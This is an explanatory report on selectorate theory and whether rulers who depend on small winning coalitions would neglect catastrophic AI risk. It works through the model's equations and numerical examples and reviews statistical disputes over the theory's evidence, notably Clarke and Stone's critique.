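# Selectorate theory and whether rulers with small coalitions neglect catastrophic AI risk

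## Winning coalitions, public goods and the AI risks in question

Selectorate theory is a political science account of how rulers stay in power and how that effort shapes their policies. It assumes that every leader, elected or not, wants to keep office and needs some group of supporters to do it. The best way to reward those supporters depends on how many there are. A ruler who depends on a few dozen generals and relatives can buy their support with contracts, jobs and permission to steal. A ruler who depends on millions of voters cannot pay each of them enough to matter, and does better by providing things everyone enjoys, such as working courts or clean water.

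Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes death or destruction on a national or global scale. This could happen through misuse, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help, or through loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop them. Selectorate theory can support different expectations about whether rulers with few supporters would neglect this risk, depending on how one classifies AI safety. If it is a public good, they would be expected to neglect it, because reducing the risk costs money and time and benefits a government's enemies as much as its friends. If it is protection for the ruler, who could die or lose power in the catastrophe, they would be expected to invest in it, since rulers who spend little on public health usually still pay for their own security.

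### The theory and its origin

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed the theory in the late 1990s. The word "selectorate" is older. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) traces the concept to Susan Shirk's 1993 study of the politics of economic reform in China. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, April 1999) set out their version and tested it on more than 2,700 leaders who held office between 1816 and 1990. The full account followed in their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), which takes up the old puzzle of why leaders who deliver peace and prosperity lose office while leaders who preside over corruption, war and misery stay in power.

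In selectorate theory, a leader holds office and a challenger wants it. The selectorate (S) is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power; if enough of its members go over to the challenger, the leader falls. Selectorates vary widely in size. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) recounts that when Richard I of England died in 1199, the choice of a successor lay with 197 barons and the pope. It counts nearly the entire Soviet electorate as part of the selectorate, because almost any citizen had some minute chance of rising to political prominence. This helped the ruling elite, who could always find a replacement for a disloyal supporter.

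Iraq under Saddam Hussein is one of their examples of a small winning coalition. Universal adult suffrage put nearly everyone in the selectorate on paper, but Saddam's hold on power depended on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen, the Takriti clan. Their large-coalition example is the United States in 1992, when Bill Clinton won the presidency with about 43 percent of the vote. One can count all of those voters as his coalition, or only as many as he needed to pass George Bush's 38 percent. Either way, it included tens of millions of people.

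Leaders reward supporters with private and public goods. Private goods, such as protection from the law, business advantages, posts for relatives and the right to take bribes, go only to members of the winning coalition. A public good is a benefit that nobody in the country can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. The four authors count national security, the rule of law, public health, education and individual liberties among public goods.

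*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) explains the choice between public goods and private rewards with an imaginary budget of $1,000. Spending it on a public good would give every person in the country a benefit worth $20. If the leader needs 10 supporters, she can instead give each of them $100, which they will prefer. If she needs 100, each would get only $10, so they will prefer the public good. The result is the same whether the leader is kind or cruel. The formal model adds taxes, a challenger's counter-offer and money the leader keeps for herself.

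The argument also depends on loyalty. A supporter who defects to a challenger has a chance of roughly W/S, the ratio of the winning coalition to the selectorate, of getting a place in the new coalition. The resulting attachment to the current leader is called the loyalty norm. Where W is small and S is large, as in Saddam's Iraq, defectors run a high risk of losing everything, so supporters stay loyal even when the leader governs badly. In a democracy the ratio is about one half and loyalty is much weaker.

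Coalition size is a matter of degree, and it overlaps with democracy but is not the same thing. In the 2001 article, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compared their index of coalition size with a standard democracy score. The correlation was 0.9995 among countries at the extremes but only 0.63 among those in between. India scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on democracy in most years but 0.75 on coalition size, which they attribute to local patrons who deliver whole blocs of votes, so that a prime minister has to satisfy the patrons more than the voters. "Small-coalition ruler" is therefore a looser label than "autocrat", and researchers dispute how well coalition size can be measured. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical method in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' book biases its results.

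### Three things people call AI safety

Whether a small-coalition ruler would neglect AI safety depends on what the term covers. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) defines it as measures that prevent accidents, misuse or other harmful consequences of AI systems. These harms range from biased outputs and privacy violations to the loss of human agency. To analyse rulers' incentives, it helps to divide the safety measures by who benefits from them.

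*Output control* means keeping what AI systems produce politically acceptable, for instance by requiring a chatbot to avoid criticising the leadership. Free information is a coordination good, a public good that helps citizens organise against a ruler, so a small-coalition ruler benefits directly from restricting it and has a strong reason to pay for this. Heavy spending on output control is therefore not evidence that the ruler is concerned about catastrophe, even if the ministry in charge classifies it as safety spending.

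*Domestic safety* means preventing loss of control or mass-casualty misuse inside the country. It includes testing models before release to see whether they could help with weapons, building shutdown mechanisms, and planning for emergencies. Everyone in the country benefits, including people whose support the ruler does not need.

*International restraint* means accepting a loss to protect people in other countries, for example by developing a dangerous capability more slowly, declining to export it, or giving a rival state the results of safety research. One measure can serve both domestic safety and international restraint, since a laboratory that keeps control of its systems also protects neighbouring countries. The test for telling them apart is whether the government would still take the measure if it considered only the effects at home.

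When people call AI safety a global public good, meaning one whose benefits cross borders, they mostly have international restraint in mind. Blomquist and colleagues compare it to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease, because no country can be excluded from the benefit and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. Scientists from China and the West had used the phrase in a joint statement in Venice in September 2024, and a Chinese working report presented in Shanghai that July had used it in its title.

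Because AI safety is a public good, each country benefits from what others pay for and is tempted to free-ride. Companies are tempted too, since a firm bears the full cost of its precautions but captures only a fraction of the benefit. Rivalry between states makes the problem worse. A government that spends on safety may fear that its competitor is spending on offensive capabilities instead, and then both end up with less safety than either wanted.

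Much of what goes into AI safety, however, is not a public good. Computing power, research funding and specialised talent are rivalrous (a chip running one experiment cannot run another), and their owners can exclude others from them. Knowledge is closer to a public good, because a published method for testing models costs nothing extra to reuse, though patents and secrecy can restrict it for a while. Some research improves both safety and capability. Blomquist and colleagues include technical alignment work, reliability improvements and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems as they grow more capable) in this class, and say that incident-response protocols, access controls and shutdown mechanisms can be cleanly separated from capability. A state may well keep to itself the research that also improves capability, for the advantage it brings.

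This matters for selectorate theory because if a good can be withheld, a ruler can hand it out selectively. Subsidised computing for a well-connected firm is a private good, even if the firm applied for the grant on safety grounds. The same budget line could be evidence of public-goods provision in one country and of patronage in another.

The harm from a small-coalition ruler's neglect also depends on how individual efforts combine to produce global safety. For some problems the total effort matters, as in phasing out the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Others are weakest-link problems, where safety depends on the least careful participant, because one careless laboratory can endanger everyone. Still others can be solved by a single breakthrough that everyone can then use. The ruler's neglect does little harm when one breakthrough is enough, but a great deal in a weakest-link problem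 if the country can build dangerous systems.

Blomquist and colleagues also note that free-riding can be avoided if some states form what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, whose members have enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good for their own benefit, whatever others do. A leading AI power might impose strict standards at home out of self-interest and make the world safer as a by-product, although Blomquist and colleagues warn that states acting alone can still contribute to a race. Their analysis treats states and firms as the units with interests, while selectorate theory examines whose interests within a state count as the "national interest".

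### Neglected public good or survival interest

Two predictions about small-coalition rulers follow, and they point in opposite directions.

Under the neglect prediction, domestic safety is another public good. Inspecting AI laboratories benefits the whole population, but the few people who keep the ruler in office would rather have the contract to build the data centre. The prediction is therefore that rulers with smaller coalitions spend less on preventing catastrophe. Results from 1999 give this some general support. Bueno De Mesquita and colleagues found that when policy failed, leaders with a large selectorate were more likely to survive than leaders with a large winning coalition. In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999), they also argue that democratic leaders put more extra resources into a war effort than autocrats do, because defeat is more likely to remove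 a democratic leader from office. If small-coalition rulers can hold back even in war, they might also hold back on preventing AI catastrophes.

The survival prediction depends on the ruler being able to keep paying his supporters, who stay loyal through a famine or a lost war because the payments continue. A catastrophe that removed the ruler as well as harming the population would end those payments and everything else he gets from office. Preventing it is worth a great deal to him personally, however few supporters he has, so he has reason to fund prevention even though millions of others also benefit. In Olson's terms, he is a privileged group of one. Small-coalition rulers might have more to protect than large-coalition rulers, since they keep more of the revenue for themselves and expect to stay in office longer.

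The disagreement therefore depends on whether the ruler expects to survive the catastrophe. To him, an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands in a distant province looks like an ordinary policy failure, but an AI system that takes over military communications does not. In between are cases where the ruler can buy protection for his own circle, such as shelters, vaccines or a separate secure network. This protection is a club good, shared within a group and closed to outsiders, and a ruler who can get it has less need to prevent the disaster itself.

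The neglect prediction would gain support if, among countries with similar wealth and AI capability, those with smaller coalitions did less testing, inspection and preparation, and if the gap held for dangers that could bring down the government. It would gain further support if money set aside for safety tended to end up with firms close to the leadership. The survival prediction would gain support if small-coalition governments strictly controlled AI in the armed forces and security services, and any model that could act against the state, but were indifferent to accidents whose victims have no political weight. It would also gain support if a small-coalition government spent as much on regime-ending risks as a comparable large-coalition one.

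Under either prediction, a ruler has little reason for international restraint beyond what protects him at home, because foreigners are not in his selectorate. The same is true of elected governments.

A ruler's spending on AI safety may be hard to interpret. A ruler who does not believe in the danger will spend nothing on it, which is indistinguishable from neglect. A ruler with a small coalition might also spend heavily out of fear of revolt. In a talk transcribed as Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita said that a leader who expects a mass uprising may, under some conditions, do best to enlarge the coalition and supply more public goods, and he gave Jerry Rawlings of Ghana as an example. Such a leader might fund AI safety to calm the public. Alternatively, the few people in the coalition might care about the issue. The basic model excludes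 that possibility by assuming that all members of the selectorate have the same tastes, which Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, regard as one of the model's two main faults.

No published study appears to test selectorate theory directly against governments' efforts on AI safety. The closest discussions are posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window* applies the theory to AI, but it focuses on how AI could shrink the coalition a ruler needs. *Democratic resilience* comes closer to the neglect prediction by arguing that democracies look further ahead on global risks, citing democratic countries whose national risk assessments cover global hazards. This is weak evidence, since a government can list a hazard without spending anything on it, and the post's own table has a label for countries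 that mention a threat without discussing it further. For now, any claim about how coalition size affects AI safety is an inference, either from the theory or from governments' records on older dangers such as air pollution, industrial accidents and earthquakes.

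## How coalition size sets the mix of public and private goods

The imaginary budget of $1,000 shows why a leader with many supporters prefers public goods, but it leaves out taxes, a rival and money for the leader to keep. In the full model, which includes all three, a ruler with very few supporters still provides public goods, up to the point where they stop paying for themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) present a compact version of the model in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) restates that version, changes one of its assumptions and works through a numerical example.

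### The budget and the challenger's offer

A country has N residents, S of whom belong to the selectorate, and the leader needs the support of W members of the selectorate to stay in office. The game repeats with no fixed end. In each round, the incumbent names a coalition of W people and proposes a policy, a challenger does the same, and the selectorate chooses between them. The incumbent needs all W members of her coalition, so she loses office if even one goes over to the challenger. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' 2002 article, the challenger also had to win at least W supporters.

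A policy consists of g units of a public good and z units of private goods for each member of the coalition. The leader can spend no more than she collects:

R + N·r·φ(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

The left side is revenue. R is income that doesn't depend on what the population does, such as oil rents or foreign aid. The rest is tax, which depends on the tax rate r, the number of residents N and their productivity φ(g). Productivity rises with the supply of public goods g, because healthy, informed and mobile people get more work done, but each extra unit adds less. On the right side, p is the price of one unit of the public good, and W·z is the cost of giving z units of private goods to each of the W coalition members. Coalition size therefore acts as the price of private goods. Giving every supporter one more unit costs 30 if there are 30 supporters and 3,000 if there are 3,000.

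A coalition member values the policy at v(g) + u(z), where v(g) is the benefit from public goods g and u(z) is the benefit from private goods z. Everyone else gets only v(g). Both functions rise at a decreasing rate, so a coalition member who already has a lot of one type of good gains little from more of it.

The challenger has nothing to lose, so his best offer for the first round spends the whole budget on the mix that supporters like most. Call that mix ĝ and ẑ. It satisfies this condition, in which a prime marks the effect of one more unit:

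v′(g) + [(N·r·φ′(g) − p) / W] · u′(z) = 0

One more unit of the public good costs p but brings in N·r·φ′(g) of extra tax. The challenger could otherwise divide the difference, its net cost, among his W supporters as private goods. At his best offer, a supporter gains as much from the extra public good as he loses in private goods. A larger W makes each supporter's share of the net cost smaller, so the best offer contains more of the public good.

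### Why the challenger cannot promise the future

The challenger can reward supporters well in his first round, but he cannot credibly say whom he will reward afterwards. In the model, this is because of affinities, a leader's personal preferences among possible supporters, based on things like friendship, ethnicity or shared ideology. Everyone knows the incumbent's affinities because she has already chosen her coalition, but nobody knows the challenger's until he takes power. He will then keep the W people he likes best, so a defector's chance of a place in the coalition is only W/S.

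Supporters also care less about later rounds than about the current one. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on each round relative to the one before it. All future rounds together are then worth δ/(1−δ) times the current round, so with δ = 0.5 the whole future counts as much as the present.

A supporter who stays loyal gets v(g) + u(z) in every round. A defector gets the challenger's generous first offer, followed by the policy of an established leader, who faces the same problem as the incumbent and so provides the same g and z. The defector is certain to enjoy the future public goods but has only a W/S chance of the private ones. The future public goods are the same on both sides and cancel out, which leaves the condition for the incumbent's survival:

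v(g) + u(z) + [δ/(1−δ)] · (1 − W/S) · u(z) ≥ v(ĝ) + u(ẑ)

The third term on the left represents the loyalty norm. It measures the private goods that a defector would probably lose, and it lets the incumbent offer less than her challenger and still survive. The term includes only private goods because a road or a clean river does nothing to discourage defection, since the defector will still have it under the next leader. When W is close to S, the term almost vanishes and the incumbent must nearly match the challenger.

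To get this result, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues simplified their model by assuming that everyone has the same tastes, that all members of the selectorate carry equal weight in the coalition, that the leader rewards all supporters equally, and that affinities are so small that they only break ties. If affinities were large, a leader could survive on personal attachment, whatever she provided.

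### The incumbent's choice and the surplus

Subject to survival, the incumbent wants to keep as much money as possible. Her retained surplus is R + N·r·φ(g) − p·g − W·z. In Zeilberger's derivation, the mix that maximises it satisfies:

[(1−δ)·S / (S − δ·W)] · v′(g) + [(N·r·φ′(g) − p) / W] · u′(z) = 0

This is the challenger's condition with the benefit from public goods multiplied by a factor that equals 1 when W equals S and falls towards 1−δ as the coalition shrinks. With δ = 0.5 and a tiny coalition, the incumbent gives public goods about half the weight that the challenger does, because her private goods also secure loyalty.

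Bueno de Mesquita and Smith leave this factor out. They assume the ruler takes her future private payments as given when she chooses this round's policy, whereas Zeilberger lets one choice apply to all rounds. Their condition leads to more public goods at every coalition size below S, but the pattern is the same.

Zeilberger's example has 10,000 residents, all in the selectorate (N = S = 10,000), and a coalition of 300, with p = 200 and R = 1,000. The functions v, u and φ are all square roots. The paper lists a discount factor of 0.55 and a tax rate of 0.5, but its printed results follow only if these values are swapped (δ = 0.5 and r = 0.55).

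With those values, the challenger's best offer is 602 units of the public good and about 52 units of private goods for each supporter, which a supporter values at √602 + √52, or about 31.7. Because of the loyalty term, each unit of benefit from the incumbent's private goods counts 1.97 times. The incumbent therefore needs √g + 1.97·√z to reach 31.7, and the cheapest way to get there is 352 units of the public good and 43 units of private goods for each supporter. Her revenue is about 104,200. She spends 70,400 on the public good and 13,000 on her supporters, and keeps 20,800.

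The table adds a coalition ten times smaller and one ten times larger. Those two rows are new calculations using Zeilberger's equations, not published results.

| Coalition size (W) | Units of public good (g) | Private goods per supporter (z) | Revenue | Surplus kept by the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 229 | 347 | 84,300 | 28,000 |
| 300 | 352 | 43 | 104,200 | 20,800 |
| 3,000 | 666 | 1.9 | 143,000 | 4,100 |

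As the theory predicts, public goods rise and private rewards fall sharply as the coalition grows. The ruler with 30 supporters keeps a third of the revenue, while the ruler with 3,000 keeps about 3 percent. But even the ruler with 30 supporters spends about 45,900 on the public good, more than four times the 10,400 or so she spends on her supporters.

A ruler also keeps a larger surplus when the selectorate is large. Suppose the coalition stays at 300 but the selectorate has only 600 people. A defector then has an even chance of a place in the next coalition, compared with 3 percent before. By the same arithmetic, the ruler has to provide about 439 units of the public good instead of 352, and her surplus drops from 20,800 to about 12,900. The Soviet elite's huge selectorate gave it this advantage.

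### Public goods that pay for themselves

A ruler who cared only about her own income, and not about winning support, would still provide much of the public good in the table because it raises tax revenue. As W shrinks towards zero, g falls to about 189 units, where one more unit costs 200 and raises exactly 200 in tax. The ruler with 30 supporters provides 229 units, so about 189 of them pay for themselves in this way.

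Coalition size affects the supply of the public good much more if the good brings in no revenue. Suppose the ruler has a fixed income of 100,000, close to what she collects with 300 supporters. The model then gives about 5 units of the public good with 30 supporters, 65 with 300 and 375 with 3,000. A hundredfold increase in the coalition multiplies the supply by about 75, compared with less than three in the original example.

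The theory therefore predicts neglect much more strongly for some public goods than for others. A ruler with a small coalition has her own reasons to build ports and vaccinate workers, but few to protect a remote wetland. The model does not include disasters, so where AI safety belongs has to be inferred. Testing a chatbot for dangerous biological knowledge adds little tax revenue in an ordinary year. Preventing an AI failure that would shut down the power grid protects the revenue the ruler depends on, so she should value it more, but only to the extent that she thinks the failure is likely.

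### How much the ruler has to lose

In the example, the ruler with 30 supporters keeps 28,000 a round, nearly seven times as much as the ruler with 3,000 supporters, and she would lose all of it in a coup or a regime-ending catastrophe.

How much this difference matters depends on what else the rulers get from office. In the 2002 model, a leader's payoff is her surplus plus a separate value of holding power, Ψ, and a deposed leader gets zero. If Ψ is small, the ruler with 30 supporters has several times as much to lose. If Ψ were 100,000, that ruler would lose 128,000 and the other 104,100, so both would have strong reasons to avoid removal. The model gives no way of estimating Ψ. It also treats every loss of office alike, although a deposed dictator may be killed while a deposed president can retire safely.

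### When citizens can rebel

In the basic model, only a rival who works within the existing rules can threaten a leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added a revolutionary who proposes new rules that require a coalition of half the population. Public goods then both help and threaten the ruler's survival, because they make citizens more content but also help them organise. In one numerical example, a rebellion has an even chance of success when the ruler provides 270 units of public goods.

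With fewer than 39 supporters, the ruler provides so few public goods that citizens are unhappy but cannot organise. With more than 662, she provides enough to keep them satisfied. Between those sizes, her usual policy would provoke a revolt. She can prevent it by cutting public goods to 233 units, so that a rebellion would probably fail, or by raising them to 465, so that few people want one. Cutting is cheaper for her with up to 494 supporters, and raising is cheaper with more.

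Public goods then stay level over a range of coalition sizes and jump at a certain point. A country whose coalition grew from 100 to 400 would get no more public goods, while one whose coalition grew from 480 to 510 would get twice as many. Oil money or foreign aid makes cutting public goods more attractive, because the ruler depends less on a productive population.

This extension combines all public goods in the single quantity g, which is a weakness. A real ruler can close newspapers and keep the roads open, which restricts coordination goods without losing much tax revenue. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith recognise the distinction in their empirical work, which focuses on freedoms such as a free press, and they note that health measures do not depend as strongly on oil and aid. An AI safety measure that gives citizens more information about the government may therefore meet resistance that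 a purely technical one would not.

### Supporters who fear a purge

The loyalty norm depends on supporters' confidence that the incumbent will keep them. Zeilberger objects that many autocrats give them no such confidence. Stalin and Mao purged their parties, and Saddam Hussein destroyed nearly all of his closest supporters. Other inner circles have been stable, as China's mostly was under Hu Jintao in the 2000s, so the assumption fits only some autocracies.

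Zeilberger tests how much loyalty matters by taking the opposite extreme, in which supporters are as unsure of their future under the incumbent as under the challenger. The loyalty term disappears, and the incumbent has to match the challenger's best offer in full. In the example with 300 supporters, she provides 602 units of the public good instead of 352 and pays each supporter 52 units instead of 43. Her surplus falls from 20,800 to zero. With 3,000 supporters, her surplus was only 4,100, so insiders' fear of losing their place matters mainly in autocracies.

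Zeilberger concludes from this that repression inside the ruling group can make it more expensive for the ruler to stay in power. Insiders may tolerate purges, or even encourage instability, because it forces the ruler to pay more. For example, with 300 supporters, a place in the coalition is worth about 56 over a lifetime when everyone is insecure and 51 when everyone is safe, even though insecurity means a 97 percent chance of losing the place each round. (These two values are also new calculations for this report.) The result depends on the penalty being mild. In the model, a purged supporter loses his private goods but still enjoys the public ones.

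Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe how Saddam Hussein, days after taking the Iraqi presidency in July 1979, called the leading figures of the government together and read out the names of 68 alleged plotters, 22 of whom he later had executed. The officials who remained cheered. In their analysis, a purge that shrinks the coalition gives the survivors larger rewards, but the average supporter expects to lose more than he gains and so opposes it in advance. A ruler therefore has to carry out the purge before anyone can react.

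The historical record fits Zeilberger's variant only in part. The purge-prone regimes were very corrupt, as the prediction of higher private rewards implies, but Stalin and Idi Amin are not known for providing generous public goods. Zeilberger acknowledges the problem and suggests that these rulers may have weakened their challengers so much that supporters had no one else to back. That is plausible, but it makes the prediction hard to refute, since one could say the same of almost any dictator who purges his circle and stays in power.

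Two of the theory's founders have since relaxed the assumption less drastically. In the original model, a new leader knows at once whom she likes. In *Political Life Cycles*, a January 2026 article by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, she finds out gradually. Each round she has some chance of recognising a supporter she does not like or trust, and she replaces those she recognises. This takes time because supporters hide their true feelings and she reassures all of them. Two of Fidel Castro's 21 original ministers were gone by the end of 1959, and he replaced four more in 1960.

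Supporters of a new leader thus have reason to fear replacement, so she must reward them well. Supporters who have lasted for years are fairly sure of staying, so an established leader can give them less. Melnick and colleagues conclude that total rewards and public goods both fall with time in office, while the share going to private goods rises. They expect this in democracies as well as autocracies and consider the effect small compared with that of coalition size. If they are right, a ruler with few supporters and decades in power should be the least willing to fund public goods, including any AI safety measure that brings her no income.

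### Public goods or club goods

A more basic objection is that large coalitions may not lead to public goods at all. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the predicted link depends on a few peculiar modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions do not justify. In their simpler models, which keep the core assumptions but avoid those choices, leaders of more inclusive regimes do not clearly rely on public goods to stay in office, though they may be more likely to provide club goods. Arena and Nicoletti still regard coalition size as important and propose revising the theory.

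The survival condition shows why a leader might prefer a club good, which benefits only the coalition, such as clinics in the districts that voted for the government. A defector risks losing the club good, as he risks losing private goods, so it helps to keep him loyal. In the example with 3,000 supporters, each unit of benefit from the club good would count 1.7 times as much towards survival as a unit from a public good, so the leader gets more support from the clinics if the two cost the same. The public good is the better choice if it raises enough extra tax, or if excluding outsiders is expensive.

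The model gives a leader only two options, a good for everybody or a payment to each supporter. When private payments become too expensive, the public good is the only option left. If the model allowed a third option, a leader with a large coalition might instead provide benefits that reach only half the country.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues partly anticipated this in 2002, when they wrote that all real policies combine public and private benefits and that institutions affect the proportions. National defence protects everyone, but a leader may award its contracts to the best bidder or to friends. Many African governments paid all farmers the same low price for their crops, then gave cheap loans, fertiliser and irrigation to the farmers they favoured. Making the prediction about proportions gives it more flexibility but does not answer Arena and Nicoletti. A benefit for half the country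 is neither a bribe nor a public good, and a leader could move from bribes to benefits of that kind without reaching the rest of the population.

Melnick and colleagues keep both kinds of goods in their 2026 model and say that empirical tests strongly support the original prediction. Such tests could be conclusive only if their measures of public goods excluded club goods. National figures for health or school spending, for example, do not show whether the money reached opposition districts.

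For AI, much depends on whether a government can exclude people from protection. Stopping a laboratory from releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen protects supporters and opponents alike, so the advantage of club goods disappears. But a government can strengthen hospitals and computer networks in some regions and not others. If Arena and Nicoletti are right, a large coalition does less to ensure that the whole population gets this second kind of protection than selectorate theory suggests.

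## Statistical tests of the theory and the disputes over them

In the model, W is a headcount, such as 300 supporters in a country of 10,000. No government publishes that number, and in many dictatorships even insiders could only guess at it. Researchers who test the theory therefore have to infer coalition size, usually from the rules by which a country chooses its leaders. Researchers use the same rules to decide whether a country is a democracy, and most of the dispute over the evidence comes from this overlap. If countries with large coalitions have better schools, the cause could be coalition size or something else about democracy.

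### How the 2003 book measured W and S

In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues scored each country in each year on W and S. Clarke and Stone describe the method in a longer 2006 version of their critique. A country gets one point toward W if its government is not military, one if the leader neither inherited office nor won an unopposed election, one if recruitment to the top office is open, and one if stable political groups compete for influence. Dividing the total by four puts W at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Three of the four items come from Polity, a dataset that rates countries' institutions on a scale from autocracy to democracy. S is 0 if the country has no legislature, 0.5 if the legislature is appointed and 1 if it is elected.

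None of these items is a count of supporters. A country scores 1 on W by meeting four conditions that any democracy must meet, so the score is a poor guide to how many votes its leader needs. The scoring rules can also give impossible results. A civilian ruler without a legislature scores at least 0.25 on W and 0 on S, so his measured coalition is larger than the pool he draws it from. Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016), in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, found that W exceeded S in 1,513 of the book's 12,459 observations. The theory's founders adjusted the formula for the loyalty norm, W/S, to avoid dividing by zero, but about 2,000 observations still had a ratio above 1, which would mean that a defector had a more than 100% chance of joining the next coalition.

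The theory's founders called their measures "crude and primitive" but thought them good enough to show the central tendencies. W, the measure of coalition size, has a correlation of about 0.8 with the democracy score and 0.99 with W/S, the measure of the loyalty norm. The model treats a large coalition and a weak loyalty norm as separate influences on a leader, but nobody can separate their effects with these data.

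### What the founders claimed

The theory's founders tested it with regressions, which estimate how much an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant. The estimate for each factor is called its coefficient. W, the coalition score, runs from 0 to 1, so its coefficient is the predicted difference in the outcome between a country with the smallest score and one with the largest.

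The founders considered what they called core public goods (civil liberties, political rights, transparency and peace) the most important test. Moving from the smallest to the largest coalition came with an improvement of four to six points on Freedom House's seven-point scales for civil liberties and political rights. Countries with large coalitions were also less likely to go to war. For more ordinary public goods, the largest coalitions came with illiteracy rates 20 to 40 percentage points lower and life expectancy nearly 13.5 years longer. Small coalitions came with more corruption, larger black markets and more construction, which the founders saw as a convenient way to hide payments to friends.

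Their estimates for economic growth were just as large. The founders imagined two countries, one with a large coalition and one with a small one, that both start with an income of $2,000 per person. After a century, the first would have $23,627 per person and the second would still have $2,000. They wrote that such institutional differences almost seemed sufficient to explain the gap between North and South Korea.

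The book's boldest claim was that W predicted these outcomes better than democracy did, even when both were in the same regression. If so, the benefits of democracy would come mainly from the number of supporters a leader has to satisfy, and much less from political culture, civic attitudes and other differences between democracies and autocracies.

### Why the founders' method left democracy out

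Clarke and Stone object to a technique called residualization. To control for democracy, the theory's founders first ran a regression that predicted each country's democracy score from W and S. They then used the residual, the part of the score that W and S could not predict, in the main regression in place of the score itself.

W and democracy mostly rise and fall together. A regression that includes both estimates each one's effect from the cases where they differ. If democracy is replaced by the part of it that W does not predict, that remainder is uncorrelated with W by construction. W's estimated effect then includes everything associated with the variation the two share, including whatever democracy contributed.

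A little algebra shows the consequence. Suppose an outcome depends on W with coefficient a and on democracy D with coefficient b:

outcome = a·W + b·D

Suppose also that D = c·W + leftover, where c is how much the democracy score rises with W. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

outcome = (a + b·c)·W + b·leftover

The coefficient on W is now a + b·c instead of a. Because the leftover is unrelated to W, a regression that includes it gives W the same coefficient as a regression that leaves democracy out. Clarke and Stone confirmed this with 2,500 observations of government spending. The coefficient on W was 7.76 both when they included the leftover and when they left democracy out.

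The choice of control variables reversed the result of the book's spending regression. The theory predicts that leaders with large coalitions spend more of national income, because leaders with small ones can keep more for themselves. The founders regressed spending as a share of GDP on W, S, population and the leftovers of both democracy and income per person. The coefficient on W was 2.32, so spending was higher by about 2.3 percent of GDP under the largest coalitions than under the smallest. Clarke and Stone reran the regression on the same 2,373 observations with the actual democracy and income variables. The coefficient became −4.47, which links larger coalitions to lower spending, and it was statistically significant.

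The formula accounts for the gap. In a similar regression on national savings, Clarke and Stone report that the democracy score rises by 1.01 with W and the logarithm of income by 3.69. In the spending regression, the coefficients on democracy and income are 2.83 and 1.07. The sum of 1.01 × 2.83 and 3.69 × 1.07 is about 6.8, almost exactly the distance from −4.47 to 2.32, and more than half of it comes from income. In this case, much of what the book attributed to coalition size arose because rich countries tend to have both large coalitions and large governments.

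Clarke and Stone repeated the exercise for the 70 coefficients in the book's two main empirical chapters. In 28 cases W or W/S lost statistical significance, and in 5 more it had a significant effect in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. The table gives some of the results.

| Outcome | Coefficient on W, book's method | Coefficient on W, actual controls | Significant after correction? |
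|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending (percent of GDP) | 2.32 | −4.47 | Yes, in the opposite direction |
| Income per person (logarithm) | 0.029 | −0.002 | No |
| Political rights (seven-point scale) | 5.85 | 1.23 | Yes |
| Illiteracy (percentage points) | −36.41 | −12.55 | Yes |
| Life expectancy (years) | 13.45 | 2.74 | Yes |
| Corruption score | 4.87 | 0.68 | No |
| Construction | −12.43 | −9.17 | No |

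The original literacy estimate was about three times too large and the life-expectancy estimate more than four times. The book's growth claim is based on the income estimate, whose corrected coefficient is practically zero. The effect on war also reversed direction, and in one version of the regression large coalitions made war significantly more likely.

Four outcomes (investment, trade, the number of doctors and immunity to measles) had a stronger link to coalition size after the correction. The construction coefficient shrank by only about a quarter, and it lost significance mainly because its standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, grew by more than 70 percent. This result is weak evidence for the theory rather than evidence against it.

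Clarke and Stone also tried a different measure of W/S, in case the book's data were at fault. The political scientist G. Bingham Powell had recorded what share of the electorate voted for the parties that formed the government, in twenty countries between 1967 and 1994. This is close to a count of a leader's supporters. Of the 32 results that Clarke and Stone tried to reproduce with this measure, 2 supported the theory, 10 contradicted it, 17 were insignificant and 3 had too little data. However, Powell collected his figures to study representation in democracies, so this test compares large coalitions with slightly larger ones. The results are a serious problem for a theory that claims to explain differences between democracies, but they provide little evidence about rulers who depend on a few dozen people.

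### Whether to control for democracy at all

The founders explained their use of residuals in a private exchange with Clarke and Stone, arguing that democracy is itself a result of coalition size (W). If a ruler with few supporters keeps elections uncompetitive, and uncompetitive elections lead to bad schools, then coalition size causes both, and a regression that holds democracy constant removes part of its effect on schools.

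Clarke and Stone replied that ordinary regression still gives the right answer to the question the book asked, as long as the unmeasured causes of democracy are unrelated to the unmeasured causes of the outcome. If they are related, using the leftover does not help, because it contains the same unmeasured causes. Their reply seems right. Someone who believes that democracy is only a consequence of W can leave it out and report the total effect, 7.76 in the simple spending regression, but can't claim that W has an effect independent of democracy, which is what made the book's findings remarkable. The data also don't show which way the causation runs, since democratic institutions could equally well make coalitions large.

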